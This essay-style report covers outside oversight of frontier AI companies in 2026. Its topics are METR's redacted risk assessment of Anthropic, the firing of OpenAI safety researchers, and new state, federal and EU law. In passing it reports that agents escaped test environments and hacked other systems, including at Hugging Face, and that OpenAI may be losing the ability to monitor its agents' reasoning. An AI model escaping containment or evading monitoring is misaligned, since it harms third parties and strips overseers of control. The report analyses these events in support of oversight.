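METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also added a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

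Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

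The safety reason is plausible. If METR is right that AI research is speeding up dangerously, publishing the most effective techniques could speed it up further. But the commercial reason would justify the same redactions, so a reader can't tell which ones were necessary for safety. An official with a duty of confidentiality could read the full text without revealing it to competitors, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena it.

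The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. In text that uncutnews.ch reprints in German in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR writes that much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. Another team with the same 100 pages might have reached a different estimate, but outsiders cannot check this without the redacted material. Redactions caused less trouble in an earlier pilot that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from exceptions it marked, the report left out nothing important to its conclusions.

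### A threshold the company set and judged

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated research. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the threshold's definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold and explains its reasoning in its risk reports.

In the August 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that Claude produced a large majority of the code the company added to its products. Anthropic said this made research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The report also included a review by Claude, which had access to internal messages, documents and code. The review may well have caught some errors, but Anthropic had trained the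 reviewer.

METR's second document of 5 November reviewed this part of the August report and concluded that Anthropic had understated the acceleration. In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected that a staff survey the company relied on had a small sample and coarse questions, and said that earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

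On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The policy applies if a company either observes the faster progress or expects it, and Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models, so it did not fully concede METR's point about the present. McCandlish had announced on the day METR published that the company was preparing its own analysis, so the timing does not prove that METR changed Anthropic's mind. Still, METR's estimate was public by then, and a company about to sell shares would have found it awkward to leave its August answer unchanged.

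### Working inside by invitation

In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR a more permanent position. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, a smaller power than it had over the November assessment. METR can publicly dispute the redactions without revealing what they cover.

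Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Readers who see a favourable review from this tier cannot know whether an unfavourable one went unpublished. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. METR had asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

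According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair on access, but METR, unlike a bank examiner, isn't backed by a public authority. A bank can't choose its examiner or end the visit, and the regulator can order the bank to change what it does.

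METR's main weakness is probably its need for access to companies' internal records, which donors can't provide. An evaluator that upsets one company may find the others less welcoming, so METR has a reason to be tactful, though its two reviews of the risk reports were not flattering. Money is probably less of a problem. METR lives on donations, takes no payment from companies for its evaluations, and announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Companies do give it free use of their models for its work.

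### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator with access to a company's files still needs employees who will tell it which ones matter. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In early October OpenAI fired him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

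The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces Korbak's account that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property.

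The three wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and urged the company to keep working with outside evaluators.

OpenAI disputes this. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* relays the Wall Street Journal's report that, according to the company, the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. OpenAI has not said what else the misconduct involved. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it agrees with the letter's recommendations and remains committed to outside evaluators.

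The public evidence isn't enough to decide between these accounts. A company can have good reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private, and some employees mishandle secrets. Mowshowitz writes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but this partly reflects OpenAI's reputation. Both sides agree that dealings with an outside safety organisation were part of the dispute.

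That alone is enough to affect METR's work. Suppose an engineer knows that the agents behaved oddly during one week in June. METR could search millions of records and miss that week, but she could mention it in a minute. If she has just seen colleagues lose their jobs after talking to METR, and doesn't know which rule they broke, her safest choice is to answer only what METR asks. METR's report would look the same whether or not she had kept something back.

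METR's test of OpenAI's monitoring systems came out on 22 October, so the relationship does not appear to have ended with the dismissals, although the three weeks of testing may have taken place before them. A written list of what staff may tell an evaluator would protect the company's secrets and let engineers check what they can say before they speak. The private interviews METR has asked for would help with staff who are still afraid.

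### What the law adds

Companies can change the rules they write for themselves. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time its models reached the third. When it released a model at the third level in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had dropped that commitment. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the newer version defined thresholds for the fourth level. The change appeared in a marked-up document on its website, but not in the main list of revisions.

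Several laws now make such policies harder to change quietly. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the American laws, which are separate from the EU's postponed duties for high-risk systems such as benefits software.

| Law | Date | Main duties or powers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and must not punish whistleblowers |
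| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Large developers undergo annual independent audits, beginning in 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

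Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the law had applied in 2024, Anthropic would have had to explain its change publicly at the time, though it could still have made the change.

SB 53 would be less help to somebody in Korbak's position. It protects staff who report a serious danger if they report it to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can deal with it. An employee who took the same concern to METR, a private evaluator, would have to rely on the company's policy or other employment law.

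Illinois is the first state to require the audits that companies have so far arranged voluntarily. An auditor required by law has a stronger position than one invited by the company, though much will depend on who hires the auditor and what the public gets to read. The yearly schedule also looks slow, since METR estimates that in the twelve months to October 2026 Anthropic's models made progress that would have taken about two years at the earlier pace.

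The European Commission has the strongest powers in the table, since it can keep a model off the European market. It may soon use some of its powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's October report on the EU's inquiries said some lawyers argue that such testing falls under the Act's exemption for research. If they are right, the law would barely cover an accident like the one at Hugging Face, where unreleased agents did the damage.

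### Evaluators with a government behind them

No US federal law does any of this yet. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news site Transformer, three major proposals were before Congress or in draft at the start of December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a public body's approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

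In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies. He went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would give its safety team back some of the time lost to faster research. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed an agreement with the White House to carry out independent evaluations, but the agreement is not a statute.

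David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. In October 2025 he had already accused Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, of using fear-mongering as a strategy for regulatory capture. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Clark and Amodei sincerely believed what they said.

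A company can sincerely believe in the danger and still prefer rules that suit it, so its sincerity doesn't answer the objection. A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October 2026. According to The Next Web, it would have overridden some state laws, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not have needed a licence. Safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would rewrite it.

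The usual capture argument, that big companies welcome expensive rules because small rivals can't afford them, is not very convincing for New York's law, which exempts developers below $500 million in revenue. Capture would be a better objection to a system of approvals that covered small companies too, and to any rule that let Anthropic and OpenAI choose evaluators that had developed while working with them.

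Evaluators can also grow too sympathetic to the company they evaluate. METR's six employees will work in Anthropic's office among people who share many of their worries, and after a year or two they may find the company's reasons for a redaction more persuasive than an outsider would. Bank supervisors have the same problem. A public body could reduce this risk by choosing the evaluators, moving them between companies and reading their unredacted reports.

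### What the public was asked

People outside the industry have had little say in how companies oversee their agents. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests. It has since gained some influence because Anthropic is in talks with it about becoming an outside evaluator. Most people affected by an agent's mistake will not get that chance. They can read a safety framework that a company must publish under state law, or vote for legislators who want stricter rules.

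The best-known attempts to consult the public date from 2023 and concerned how a chatbot should behave. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a written set of principles that it calls a constitution. In one of these attempts, it and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on each other's proposals. Staff merged the most widely supported proposals into a public constitution, about half of which overlapped with the company's own. A test model trained on the public version showed less social bias than one trained on the company's version, and did equally well on language and mathematics.

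The experiment changed little. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it had added one principle from it to their constitution, on respect for disability rights. Anthropic's own staff wrote the much longer constitution published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts.

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of consulting people about how AI should behave. In August 2025 it reported that it had surveyed about 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't.

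In both cases the company chose the questions and decided which answers to use, much as Amsterdam did with its welfare recipients. Participants were asked what a model should say to its users, but not whether a company should run 30,000 agents with 50 cases a week going to people, or how long it should wait before letting one model build the next. A legislature that already makes companies publish their safety frameworks could also require them to take comments on a draft and answer the substantial ones in writing. Commenters would not have the evidence that Anthropic redacted, but they could object to the waiting period without it.
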